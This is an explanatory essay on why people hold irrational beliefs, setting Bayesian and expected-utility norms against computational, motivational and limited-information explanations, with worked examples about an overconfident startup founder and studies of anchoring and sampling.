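# Computational and Motivational Sources of Human Irrationality, and the Standards for Modelling Rational Agents

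## Irrational beliefs and the explanations offered for them

People often hold beliefs and make choices that break the rules of logic, probability and decision theory. Psychologists and behavioural economists have documented many such cases but still disagree about how to explain them. Some researchers attribute the errors to limits on time, memory and processing, and others to what people want to be true. A third group holds that many apparent errors are sound inferences from poor information. Which explanation is correct affects what would help. Extra time to think should help someone who ran out of it, but it does little for someone who has seen only a skewed set of facts, and it may do harm if the person uses it to build a better case for the answer they already wanted.

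One example will serve throughout. The founder of a new company puts its chance of success at 80%, when the evidence supports 20%.

### The usual norms

Calling 80% a mistake requires a standard, and the usual standards come from logic, probability theory and the theory of rational choice. Logic deals with what follows for certain. *Foundations of Rationality* (Chater, 2025) gives the example that "all As are Bs" and "x is an A" together imply that x is a B, whatever A, B and x are. Very little about a new company can be deduced with certainty, so the standard for judging the founder's 80% comes mostly from probability theory.

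Applied to belief, probability theory treats confidence as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Take a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The numbers on them must not be negative and must add up to 1, and confidence in any broader claim must equal the sum over the possibilities in which that claim holds. Beliefs that fit together in this way are coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the cost of incoherence with a person who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its opposite. If that person pays for bets in line with those confidences, $75 buys a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 buys one that returns $100 if it is false. The pair costs $105 and pays back $100 whatever happens. (Someone who hates gambling would refuse both bets, so the argument does not persuade everyone.)

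The founder passes this test, because believing that success is 80% likely and failure 20% likely is coherent. The problem must therefore be in how the belief relates to the evidence. A further norm, Bayesian updating, governs that relation. The reasoner starts with a prior probability and revises it according to how well each hypothesis predicts the new evidence, which gives a posterior probability.

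Here is one update, with invented figures. Suppose that 10% of comparable companies succeed, and that the founder takes this as the prior. Then an early customer signs a contract. Suppose that 45% of the companies that go on to succeed land such a contract, and so do 20% of those that go on to fail. Out of 1,000 companies, 100 succeed, and 45 of these had the contract. The other 900 fail, and 180 of these had it too. So 225 companies had an early contract, 45 of them succeeded, and 45 out of 225 is 20%. In symbols, with H for success and E for the contract:

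P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.45 × 0.10 / 0.225 = 0.20

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds of success are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence given success divided by its probability given failure, is 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4, which is again a probability of 20%.

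The contract doubles the founder's chances. But to get from the same prior to 80%, the founder would have to treat the contract as 36 times more probable for a future success than for a future failure. Alternatively, the founder could weigh the contract correctly and start from a prior of 64%. Bayesians disagree about whether that second founder is irrational. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, so on their view a founder who has not yet seen the records of comparable companies breaks no rule by starting at 64%. Objective Bayesians also want priors to be free of bias, which for them means spread roughly evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to depart from that. On either view, the evidence against 80% is the record of other companies, which someone has to check.

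The norm for choice is expected utility. List the possible outcomes of an act, give each a number (its utility) for how much the person prefers it, multiply each number by the probability of that outcome given the act, and add up. Then choose the act with the highest total:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* considers a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Two walkers who face the same chance of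 rain and rank the outcomes identically should therefore act differently if one minds getting wet more than the other. Seeing someone leave without an umbrella is not enough to tell whether they chose badly.

### Bad beliefs, bad choices and blame

Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs in the way that best fits the evidence. Instrumental rationality is choosing what best serves one's goals, whatever they are. The founder's choice is instrumentally rational even though it rests on an epistemically irrational belief. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the founder, failure 0, and staying in a salaried job 40. If the founder believes the chance of success is 80%, starting the company has an expected utility of 80, so quitting the job is the right choice *given that belief*. At 20%, the expected utility is only 20, and the founder should keep the job. Expected utility theory does not assess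 where the belief came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as part of "a minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

A less accurate belief can also serve a person better. A founder who puts their chance of success at 80% may pitch better and persevere longer than one who puts it at 20%, and so may do better by their own standards, even if 20% is the more accurate estimate. Whether this benefit would make the higher estimate rational in any sense is part of a long dispute over which norms should apply.

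Writers on irrationality surprisingly often overlook a second distinction, between finding that someone has departed from a norm and judging them irrational. Everybody departs from the Bayesian norms. Taken literally, these require infinitely precise confidence levels and complete certainty in every truth of logic, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. If "ought" implies "can", failing to meet that standard is no fault. Other departures are momentary slips, and some occur because the person answered a somewhat different question from the one the researcher had in mind.

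In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, "What are the odds of your business succeeding?" The average answer was 8.1 out of 10. About 81% put their odds at 7 out of 10 or better, and 33% put them at 10 out of 10. Yet earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner.

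The gap is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the question did not define success, while the survival studies counted a company as ended when it changed hands, even if the owner sold it at a large profit. Half of the owners had also been in business for a year or more, and so had already outlasted some of the failures in the statistics. The owners' ratings of similar businesses are better evidence, since they presumably meant the same thing by success in both answers. They put the odds for "any business like yours" at only 5.9 out of ten on average; 68% rated their own chances higher than that of similar businesses, and 5% rated them lower. Their confidence also had almost nothing to do with their preparation. Nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, together accounted for about 1% of the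 variation in the odds they gave. As a group, these owners were too confident. This does not show that any particular owner was, though it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify ten out of ten for a company about a year old.

### Three explanations of one founder

Suppose, then, that the founder's 80% really is too high. Where did it come from?

The founder's 80% estimate may come from limited information. Founders who fail do not give many talks, and this founder may have met ten others, eight of whom did well. That figure is correct for those ten people, so the founder reasoned soundly from a bad sample.

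Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, tested how much a skewed sample can change people's judgments. They showed some participants five companies worth over a billion dollars, each listed with the name of a founder who had graduated from college. Others saw the same companies, each with the name of a co-founder who had dropped out. Everyone then bet, for a $1 bonus, on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have built such a company. Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of a control group that saw no examples and 32% of those who had seen dropouts.

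Five names produced a difference of 55 percentage points, which is very large. Wishful thinking cannot explain it, because random assignment spread any fondness for graduates or dropouts evenly across the groups. A yes-or-no bet can exaggerate a small shift in belief, but most participants also reported at least fair confidence in their bets. Limited information is not a clean explanation either, because all 857 people in the analysis who saw examples had confirmed that the researchers picked those examples to fit one side and that counterexamples existed. They failed to correct for a skew they knew about, which looks more like a fault in handling information than a lack of it.

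The second candidate is limited processing. An explanation that traces an error to limited time, memory or processing is called computational. The founder may have all the relevant facts but be unable to work through every way the next five years could go, so the founder imagines a few futures and counts how many end well. Chater describes a family of theories in which the mind does something similar, drawing samples when exact calculation is infeasible, and notes that sampling may explain some systematic errors in judging probability.

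Random sampling alone could make one founder overconfident, but it does not explain why the owners in the survey leaned so heavily towards overconfidence. If the true chance of success is 20% and a founder imagines three futures at random, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least two of them end in success. But about half of all founders who did this would imagine no success at all, and the average estimate over many founders would stay at 20%. A computational explanation of the survey result has to add that some futures come to mind more easily than others. This is plausible, since a founder has usually written down the plan in which everything works and has rarely written down the others.

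The founder may instead have wanted the answer to be 80%. A motivational explanation traces the error to a directional motive, the wish to reach a particular conclusion, as opposed to an accuracy motive, the wish to be right. Reasoning changed by a directional motive is called motivated reasoning. For example, the founder might believe a friendly email from an investor after one reading, but read a discouraging market report three times looking for a flaw.

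Cooper and colleagues favour a similar explanation, drawing on psychological work on "post-decisional bolstering", the tendency to exaggerate the attractions of an option after choosing it. The business owners they surveyed had clearly committed themselves. The median owner was working 60 hours a week or more, and 67% had put in at least $10,000. But the survey did not measure their confidence before they became owners, so it cannot distinguish those who persuaded themselves to be optimistic after the decision from those who went into business because they were already optimistic. The data fit the motivational explanation, but they also fit the explanation that owners are optimistic because their plan for success comes to mind first.

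More than one explanation can apply to the same belief. For example, a founder can meet the wrong people, think too little about what they said, and enjoy the belief that results.

### What a model of a rational agent is for

Each of these explanations relies on a model of a rational agent, which describes what someone with certain evidence, goals and perhaps limits would believe or do if they followed the norms. Researchers use such models to predict, explain or judge behaviour, and a model can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another.

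The 20% calculation is a good standard for judging the founder's belief but a poor way to predict it, since the founder will say 80%. A bank could predict much better with a crude rule, which is to ask owners about the odds of businesses like theirs and add about two points out of ten. On the 1988 figures, that rule gets the average answer right but does not explain it. Arguments about rationality go wrong when people judge a model's performance at one of these tasks by its performance at another. Expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this does not settle whether people *should* decide by it. Likewise, a faultless norm may still be a poor description of how people decide.

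Given the many documented errors in human reasoning, some psychologists would give up rational models as descriptions of thought. Chater objects that this disregards the obvious rational patterns in behaviour, such as making plans and following them step by step. Even to say that the founder *believes* the company will succeed is to expect certain actions, like signing a lease. Another response is to split the mind into a fast, intuitive, error-prone system and a slow, deliberate, more rational one. Chater finds this unsatisfying because rational models have done best in vision and the control of movement, which are among the fastest and least reflective mental processes. Chater also describes a third approach, which keeps the rational models and builds the thinker's limits into them.

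Explaining behaviour this way can become too easy. In *Rational Analysis*, Anderson (2025) describes the method he introduced in 1990. The researcher specifies the goals of the mental system, models the environment to which it is adapted, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the best possible behaviour and compares it with experiments. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher revises and tries again. Critics reply that with enough revision a theorist can invent an environment in which almost any behaviour is optimal, and they call the results "just-so stories". A theorist could easily invent one for the founder by assuming that investors back only people who are at least 80% sure.

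Such a story needs support from evidence about the environment that does not come from the behaviour itself. Anderson concedes that most of these models lack such evidence, but his model of memory has some. It assumes a certain pattern in how often and how recently people have needed a given piece of information. Anderson and a colleague reasoned that each word in a headline requires the reader to recall what it refers to, so they checked the pattern against headlines in the *New York Times* and found similar statistics. For the founder, the equivalent would be data on what investors fund.

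### The problem and the steps

A last distinction concerns what a rational model describes. One can describe the problem that a mind solves, or the steps by which it solves it. The neuroscientist David Marr called these the computational and the algorithmic levels, and put a third level beneath them for the physical hardware. (Marr's "computational" refers to the problem, whereas a computational explanation of an error is mostly about the steps. The clash of terms is unfortunate but well established.)

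Many procedures can solve the same problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A person could calculate every expected value and compare them, pick whatever pays best in the most likely outcome, or imagine a few outcomes and average them. In the founder's decision, the job is worth 40 and the company has a 20% chance of paying 100. The full calculation favours the job, 40 to 20. The second procedure also favours the job, because the most likely outcome is that the company fails and pays nothing. Someone who averages three random outcomes will choose the job about nine times in ten and the company otherwise.

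When the true chance of success is 20%, the choice alone reveals little about the steps behind it. At 45%, someone who does the full calculation would choose the company, 45 to 40, while someone who uses the shortcut would still choose the job, because failure is still the likelier outcome. Errors help researchers tell such procedures apart because different procedures go wrong in different cases.

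The thinker's limits have to come in somewhere between the two descriptions. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) propose defining the problem first and considering the limits somewhat separately, at intermediate levels where one can ask how best to use a limited mind. Resource rationality starts from that question and counts the time and effort of thinking as part of the problem.

The role of motives is harder to identify, because two different explanations are consistent with the founder's estimate of 80%. Perhaps the founder's mind is solving a different problem, such as staying committed to a plan that has already used up the savings, and solving it rather well. Or it may still be estimating the chance of success, with the wish to succeed affecting only which futures come to mind.

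## Errors that come from limited processing

The 20% estimate for the founder's company took one line of arithmetic because there were only two hypotheses, success and failure, and one piece of evidence. A real forecast has many more. Suppose the company's fate depends on 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first customer renews and whether a rival cuts its prices. The answers can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Bayesian updating requires P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, and if the answers affect one another in complicated ways, calculating P(E) exactly requires adding a term for every combination. Each additional question doubles the number of terms. With 40 questions there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and considering one per second would take about 35,000 years.

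Everyone who forecasts takes shortcuts because their processing capacity is limited, and a computational explanation attributes errors to those shortcuts. To be useful, the explanation has to specify which shortcuts a mind with particular limits would take, because otherwise limited processing could explain any mistake.

### Bounded rationality

In two papers published in 1955 and 1956, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a theory of rational choice has to include both the chooser's mental limits and the structure of the surroundings. He called this approach bounded rationality. He illustrated the problem with chess, where finding the best move for certain would mean considering about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations. He thought people often "satisfice", which means they take the first option that is good enough.

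Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe someone who must choose one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so the person takes it and never looks at the other five, one of which might have paid $20. Whether stopping was a mistake depends on how much time and effort it would have taken to keep looking.

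The term "bounded rationality" later became looser. In the research on biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s, it often meant little more than that people rely on heuristics, which are fast but fallible rules of thumb. Psychologists went on to propose so many heuristics that, according to Lieder and Griffiths, it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Researchers in artificial intelligence had a tighter definition, because they had to design programs for machines with a fixed speed and memory. A program is "bounded-optimal" for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Some program always meets that standard, even on a pocket calculator with one second to work, where no program could do the founder's 40-question sum.

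### The resource-rational objective

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same definition to people. Their starting point is the mind that would bring a person the highest expected utility over a lifetime, out of all the minds that a human brain could support. Nobody can calculate with that, so they divide life into episodes and ask which heuristic is best for a single judgement or decision:

h* = argmax over h in H_B of { E[u(result) | s₀, h, B, env] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ) | s₀, h, B, env] }

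Here E[…] is an average weighted by probability, and "argmax" picks out the h that makes the quantity in braces as large as possible.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | A heuristic, here any procedure for reaching a judgement or decision |
| H_B | All the heuristics that the person's brain, B, can carry out |
| s₀ | The starting state: what the person observes and what they already believe |
| env | The environment: which situations the person meets, and how often |
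| u(result) | How good the resulting judgement, decision or change of belief is for the person |
| t_h | How long the heuristic takes |
| ρ | The mental resources, such as working memory, that it uses or blocks meanwhile |
| λ | What a unit of those resources would be worth, per unit of time, in some other use |

The formula takes the average benefit of a way of reasoning and subtracts the average value of the resources it uses. A founder who must sign a lease within the hour has a high λ, so a rough guess may be better than a careful study, even though the study would have been better on a free afternoon.

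People rarely know their environment completely, so a second version of the formula averages over all the environments consistent with a person's information, which may come from experience, other people or evolution. A forecasting habit that worked well for the founder in a large, stable firm could be resource-rational in this sense and still fail badly in a new company.

The founder does not solve this equation before each decision, since finding the best heuristic would take far more thought than the decision itself. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the search, so that the person just follows a simple rule. (Whether people *ought* to meet this standard is a separate question.) Their method for working out what the rule might be has five steps:

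1. Describe the problem that the mind is solving, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose which mental operations could approximate that solution, what each one costs, and what extra accuracy is worth.
3. Find the procedure, built from those operations, that best balances accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Where the two differ, revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

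A modeller may stop at the last step even when people still perform much worse than predicted, and can then conclude that people are not resource-rational at some task.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay too near its starting point. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it stopped on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had stopped on a higher number, although that number was irrelevant to the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, or anchor, and adjust it, but stop too soon.

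Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) argued that stopping "too soon" can be the best policy when adjusting takes time. In their model, a person holds one number in mind and considers another one nearby. If the new number is more plausible, the person moves to it. If it is less plausible, the person moves with a probability equal to the ratio of its plausibility to the current number's, so they move to a number half as plausible half the time. Statisticians call this procedure Markov chain Monte Carlo. After enough steps, the person visits each number in proportion to its posterior probability, wherever they began, but if they stop before then, the starting point still influences the answer.

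How many steps are worth taking? Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The anchor is 40 units from the right answer, and each step of adjustment leaves 80% of the remaining gap. A unit of error costs 1. After t steps the total cost is:

total cost = 40 × 0.8ᵗ + (cost of a step) × t

| Steps taken | Bias left | Total cost if a step costs 1 | Total cost if a step costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
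| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 20.4 | **32.4** |
| 10 | 4.3 | **14.3** | 44.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 80.5 |

The first step removes 8 units of error, and every later step removes less than the one before. If the penalty is 1 per step and 1 per unit of error, the best policy is to stop after 10 steps, because the tenth removes 1.07 units and the eleventh would remove only 0.86. This leaves 4.3 units of bias. If the penalty per step rises to 4, the best policy is to stop after 4 steps, which leaves 16.4 units. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so if the penalty for error also quadrupled, the best stopping point would return to 10 steps.

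A person cannot base the number of steps on the anchor's distance from the truth, since knowing that distance would mean knowing the answer. The number has to suit the kind of problem instead, so the bias should grow in proportion to the distance. For example, an anchor 80 units off would leave a bias of 8.6 units after 10 steps.

None of this explains why anyone would start from a number on a wheel. One defence is that in ordinary conversation, a question like "Is it more than 65?" suggests that the answer is near 65. That inference is reasonable for most questions, but much less so when you have watched a wheel produce the number.

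### Making time or errors expensive

The model predicts that people will adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for error is higher. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested both predictions. Participants studied ten earlier bus departures, then saw when a fictional commuter reached the stop and predicted when he would get on a bus. They started each prediction with 100 points, which counted towards a small cash bonus. In some rounds they lost 30 points per second, in some they lost 10 points per unit of error, and in others they lost points for both or for neither.

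The researchers then measured how closely predictions followed the actual departure times. If the bus left ten minutes later but predictions were only four minutes later, they counted this as a 40% adjustment. In one experiment, 24 people supplied their own starting points. In another, 43 people first answered a question that gave them an anchor, such as whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time.

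| What cost points | Adjustment, own anchor | Adjustment, supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Both predictions held in both experiments, but some details fit less well. When people lost points only for taking time, the best strategy was to click anywhere immediately, but they still covered a fifth to a quarter of the distance. Perhaps they did this out of habit, since errors in ordinary life usually have consequences. The supplied anchors also had surprisingly little effect. In the researchers' bus timetable example, the high and low anchors would be 20 minutes apart, but the starting points inferred from people's answers were only about three minutes apart.

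A more serious problem with the measure is that nobody could have scored 100%, because the experimenters drew each departure time at random. Even an ideal forecaster, who knew when the commuter arrived and how late the buses usually ran, would have guessed too early on days when the bus happened to be very late. Some of what Lieder and colleagues count as anchoring is therefore error that nobody could have avoided. This does not explain why the costs changed people's answers, but a series of small adjustments is not the only possible explanation. A hurried person who pays less attention to the arrival time would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments, which used only two levels of each cost, also cannot distinguish gradual changes in effort from a switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

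Some evidence also comes from memory load. Epley and Gilovich found that people adjusted less from their own anchors while holding eight letters in mind, covering 72% of the distance compared with 101% otherwise. The stepwise model can reproduce that result and many older ones, but only with a lot of freedom in how it is fitted. In the best fit for one experiment on rewards for accuracy, people took 5 steps without a reward and 1,000 with one. Even then, the model predicted that rewards would reduce anchoring by 42%, but the actual reduction was 8%.

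If anchoring comes from adjustment that ends early, people with less time should end up nearer the anchor. The newest evidence goes against this prediction. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, report four preregistered studies with 898 people in total, and did not find this effect in any of them. They also object that the bus task is so unlike the usual anchoring tasks that it is hard to say whether its effects are anchoring.

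Their own studies are uneven tests of whether a time limit strengthens anchoring. In two of them, one on distances between cities and one on counting letters, the anchors did not pull estimates towards them even when people had plenty of time, so there was no effect for a time limit to strengthen. The anchors did work in a study of river lengths, where high anchors raised estimates by 1,507 km without a time limit and by 1,629 km with one, a difference well within chance. But the limit applied to a list of 30 rivers, of which only the first six counted, and most people in a hurry left the end of the list blank. The median time works out at about nine seconds per river without the limit and between seven and ten seconds with it, so the limit may not have shortened anyone's thinking about the six rivers that counted.

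The remaining study, which is harder to dismiss, put a time limit on each of several standard anchoring questions. The anchors shifted people's estimates, but the time limit made no detectable difference. A defender of the resource-rational model can reply that nobody was rewarded for accuracy, so participants might have stopped after 4 steps anyway, and a deadline that allowed 10 would not have affected them. This reply is fair, but it would be more convincing if the model's supporters had said beforehand which deadlines should matter. There is decent evidence that people put less effort into an estimate when they have more to lose by taking longer, but much weaker evidence that anchoring results from ending a series of steps early.

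### A few samples in place of a full calculation

The anchoring model is a rational process model, which describes the steps of thought as an approximation to ideal inference. Many such models rely on sampling, as when the founder imagines a few futures and counts how many end well. If the true chance of success is 20%, two randomly imagined futures can only give estimates of 0%, 50% or 100%, and the estimate will be at least 50% about 36% of the time. With ten futures this happens about 3% of the time, and with a hundred practically never.

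Drawing more samples improves decisions but takes time. Lieder and Griffiths describe an analysis by Vul and colleagues of how many samples to draw when a person faces a long series of choices. In an invented example, one of two boxes holds a prize, and it is the left one 70% of the time. Someone who imagines one outcome and acts on it will choose the left box 70% of the time and win 58% of the rounds. Someone who imagines three outcomes and follows the majority will win 61%. If imagining each outcome takes one second and opening a box takes three, the first person wins about 14 prizes per 100 seconds and the second about 10. Imagining three outcomes wins more prizes per hour only when acting is slow. If opening a box takes 100 seconds, for example, it wins slightly more than imagining one.

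Vul and colleagues found that deciding from a single sample, or imagined outcome, is best when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining one. This could explain the old puzzle of probability matching, in which people pick each option about as often as it pays off instead of always picking the better one. Probability matching may just be a sensible way to get through many small choices quickly, even though it looks like a failure to understand the odds.

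When evidence arrives piece by piece rather than all at once, a person could update with a *particle filter*, a procedure that keeps a fixed number of hypotheses ("particles") in mind. The person starts by drawing the hypotheses at random from the prior. Each time evidence arrives, the person gives each hypothesis a weight equal to the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The person's new confidence in a claim is the share of the total weight on hypotheses in which the claim is true. The person then draws a new set of hypotheses from the old one in proportion to the weights, so those that predicted the evidence well are copied more often and tend to replace those that predicted it poorly.

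The founder's early contract shows how much the number of hypotheses matters. As before, 10% of comparable companies succeed, and 45% of future successes and 20% of future failures get such a contract, so the correct posterior is 20%. If the founder imagines ten futures, typically one is a success and nine are failures. The success gets a weight of 0.45 and the failures get 0.20 each, or 1.80 together. Dividing 0.45 by the total of 2.25 gives the correct 20%, but not every draw of ten futures has this mix of successes and failures.

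| Futures in mind | Chance that none is a success | Average estimate after the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 13% |
| 10 | 35% | 18% |
| 100 | About 1 in 38,000 | 20% |

Most founders who imagine only two futures imagine no successes, so their estimated chance of success stays at 0% whatever the contract's terms. For the 18% who imagine one success and one failure, the contract moves the estimate to 69%. When founders imagine a hundred futures, about three-quarters of them end up with estimates between 14% and 25%.

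A small set of hypotheses also makes the order of the evidence matter. Exact updating gives the same posterior whether a bad quarter comes before or after a good contract. In a filter with ten futures, however, a bad quarter that comes first may remove the last future in which the company succeeds, and the contract then cannot raise the probability of success. Statisticians avoid this by adding new hypotheses from time to time. People may do this too, but someone who has stopped imagining that a company could succeed might need more than a contract to start again.

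### Why extreme events come to mind

Plain sampling could not explain why the owners in the survey leaned towards overconfidence. The particle filter explains it even less well, because it makes founders too pessimistic on average. A computational explanation still has to assume that some futures come to mind more often than their probability warrants.

People tend to consider only a few outcomes, often the best and the worst, which can make them too afraid of flying and too fond of lotteries. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this may happen because people focus their limited attention on the possibilities that matter most. Lieder (2020) offers the same kind of explanation for the availability bias, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind.

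An example, again with invented numbers, shows why this could be sensible. A bet with a 99% chance of winning $5 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000 loses about $5 on average, so a person who cares only about money should refuse it. Someone who imagines five outcomes in proportion to their probability will miss the $1,000 loss about 95% of the time and accept the bet.

Suppose instead that outcomes come to mind in proportion to their probability multiplied by the size of the stake. The disaster then counts for 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the win for 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so about two-thirds of the imagined outcomes are disasters. To correct for this, the person weights each imagined outcome by one divided by its stake and takes the weighted average. With the same number of imagined outcomes as before, five, this person refuses the bet 79% of the time.

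People who sample this way choose far better than people who sample fairly, but their beliefs about the danger are much less accurate. About 13% of the time, all five outcomes they imagine are disasters, and reweighting cannot correct the estimate because the sample contains nothing else. Averaged over many people, the estimated chance of disaster is about 14%, when the true chance is 1%.

A big success might come to the founder's mind too often because it is an extreme event, even without wishful thinking. Losing one's savings is also extreme, so on this account an owner with a lot to lose and little to gain should be too pessimistic, whereas wishful thinking would make the same owner too optimistic.

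### Isolated errors

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in a commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths's article, think this account is far too generous to people. People drive drunk. Hundreds have died taking selfies, misjudging a fatal risk to gain a few more followers. Parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord, and pilots use checklists because nobody should trust memory when lives depend on it. In such cases, a moment's thought would have taken almost no effort. Davis and Marcus add that ordinary forgetfulness cannot be a fixed limit of the brain, since people can greatly improve their memory with techniques such as picturing each item at a place along a familiar route.

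Lieder and Griffiths reply that single errors prove nothing, because the objective is a heuristic's average performance over all the situations a person meets. Deciding how long to think is itself hard, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes act on impulse and sometimes dither. Suppose a quick rule saves 1 unit of effort per use compared with a careful one, but once in 10,000 uses makes a mistake that loses 5,000 units. The mistakes lose an average of 0.5 units per use, which is less than the effort saved, so the quick rule is better even though each mistake looks stupid when it happens.

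This is correct about single errors, but drunk driving is a common situation known to cause terrible harm, so it belongs in the average. On memory, Lieder and Griffiths concede that the brain's capacity alone does not explain the failures. They suggest that memory is better suited to problems that mattered during evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, than to remembering ten-digit numbers. That may well be true, but it is open to the old complaint that such evolutionary explanations are just-so stories.

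They respond to that complaint by saying that every assumed limit needs its own evidence or test. They agree with several other commentators that measuring such limits has become the bottleneck of the approach. They also deny setting out to show that people are rational. They treat optimality as an assumption that helps to find good models, and they accept that even a long run of successful models could not prove it true.

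The approach is more persuasive where researchers have used it to measure how far people fall short, or to predict something new. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, and about 55% of their planning steps matched the best strategy. In simple visual judgements, people gather too much evidence before they decide, although the usual complaint is that they think too little.

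In another case, a computer search for the best heuristic for choosing between bets produced a rule that nobody had described before. The rule is to look only at what each bet pays in its most likely outcome, and to take the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this rule, specifically in the kind of problem where it is the best one. Inventing explanations for errors that were already known would not have uncovered it.

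### Judgements that move the wrong way

In most of the errors so far, people move too little or move erratically around the right answer. A shortage of time could plausibly explain these errors, but it is harder to see why it would make someone move in the opposite direction from the one the evidence supports. Mandelbaum and colleagues challenged Lieder and Griffiths with two such "anti-Bayesian" cases.

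One such error is a version of the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. Three boxes of the same size are stacked. Box A weighs 250 g and the other two weigh 30 g each. People who lift A alone, and then all three together, report that A alone feels heavier, even though the stack includes A and so must weigh more.

Lieder and Griffiths answer with a Bayesian model in which people estimate an object's volume and density separately, pull each estimate towards what is typical, and multiply the two. An invented example shows how this can make A seem heavier than the stack even though it is lighter. A has a volume of 1 box and a density of 250 g per box, while the stack has a volume of 3 boxes and a density of about 103 g per box. The typical volume is 2 boxes, and estimates move halfway towards it. The typical density is 175 g per box, and estimates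 move a fifth of the way towards it. A then seems to weigh 1.5 × 235, or about 353 g, and the stack 2.5 × 118, or about 294 g.

A Bayesian procedure can produce the illusion, but only by leaving out the fact that A is in the stack, which everyone lifting the boxes knows. A computational explanation would have to show why using that fact requires too much processing, and the model does not address this.

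The other case is belief polarization, in which people's beliefs diverge after they see the same evidence. In an experiment Batson published in 1975, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fabricated news report about newly discovered letters in which the writers of the New Testament admitted to fraud. Believers who rejected the report did not change their minds. Those who accepted it believed more strongly afterward that Jesus was divine.

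Lieder and Griffiths reply that other researchers have already published rational analyses of belief polarization. In some of these, people who see evidence against their view conclude that its source is unreliable. That does not fit Batson's believers very well, since the ones whose faith grew were the ones who had accepted the report. Even where such an analysis fits, it does not support the claim that limited processing explains polarization, because it starts from people's existing beliefs about the evidence and its source, and its conclusions would be the same for someone with unlimited time to think.

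## Errors that come from limited information

Even someone with unlimited time to think can reason only from the evidence they have. There may be too little of it, it may be a skewed sample, or it may be good but come from a source the person doubts. In each case, a sound reasoner can end up far from the truth and look biased to anyone who knows more.

An error comes from limited information rather than bad processing if an ideal reasoner with the same evidence and background beliefs as the person would reach the same conclusion. Otherwise, the person mishandled the evidence. This test is hard to apply because researchers can usually see the evidence but not the background beliefs.

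### Too little evidence and skewed evidence

Two founders each have one early contract and no other evidence about whether their companies will succeed. The contract raises one founder's estimated chance of success from a prior of 10% to 20%, and the other's from 64% to 80%. The second founder looks deluded, even though both updated correctly.

More evidence would bring the two founders' estimates closer together. Suppose that each quarter provides independent evidence, and that a bad quarter is twice as probable for a company that will fail as for one that will succeed. After one bad quarter, the founders put the chance of success at 11% and 67%. After five, they put it at about 1% and 11%. A founder who explained away the bad quarters might still put it at 80%.

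A skewed sample is harder to correct, because more evidence of the same kind does not help. Suppose that 20% of companies succeed, and that a founder who succeeded is 16 times as likely to give a talk as one who failed. For every 80 failed founders who give talks, 20 × 16 = 320 successful ones do, so 80% of the speakers succeeded. Someone who hears ten talks and treats the speakers as typical will estimate the chance of success at about 80%. After a thousand talks, they will still estimate about 80%, but with much more confidence.

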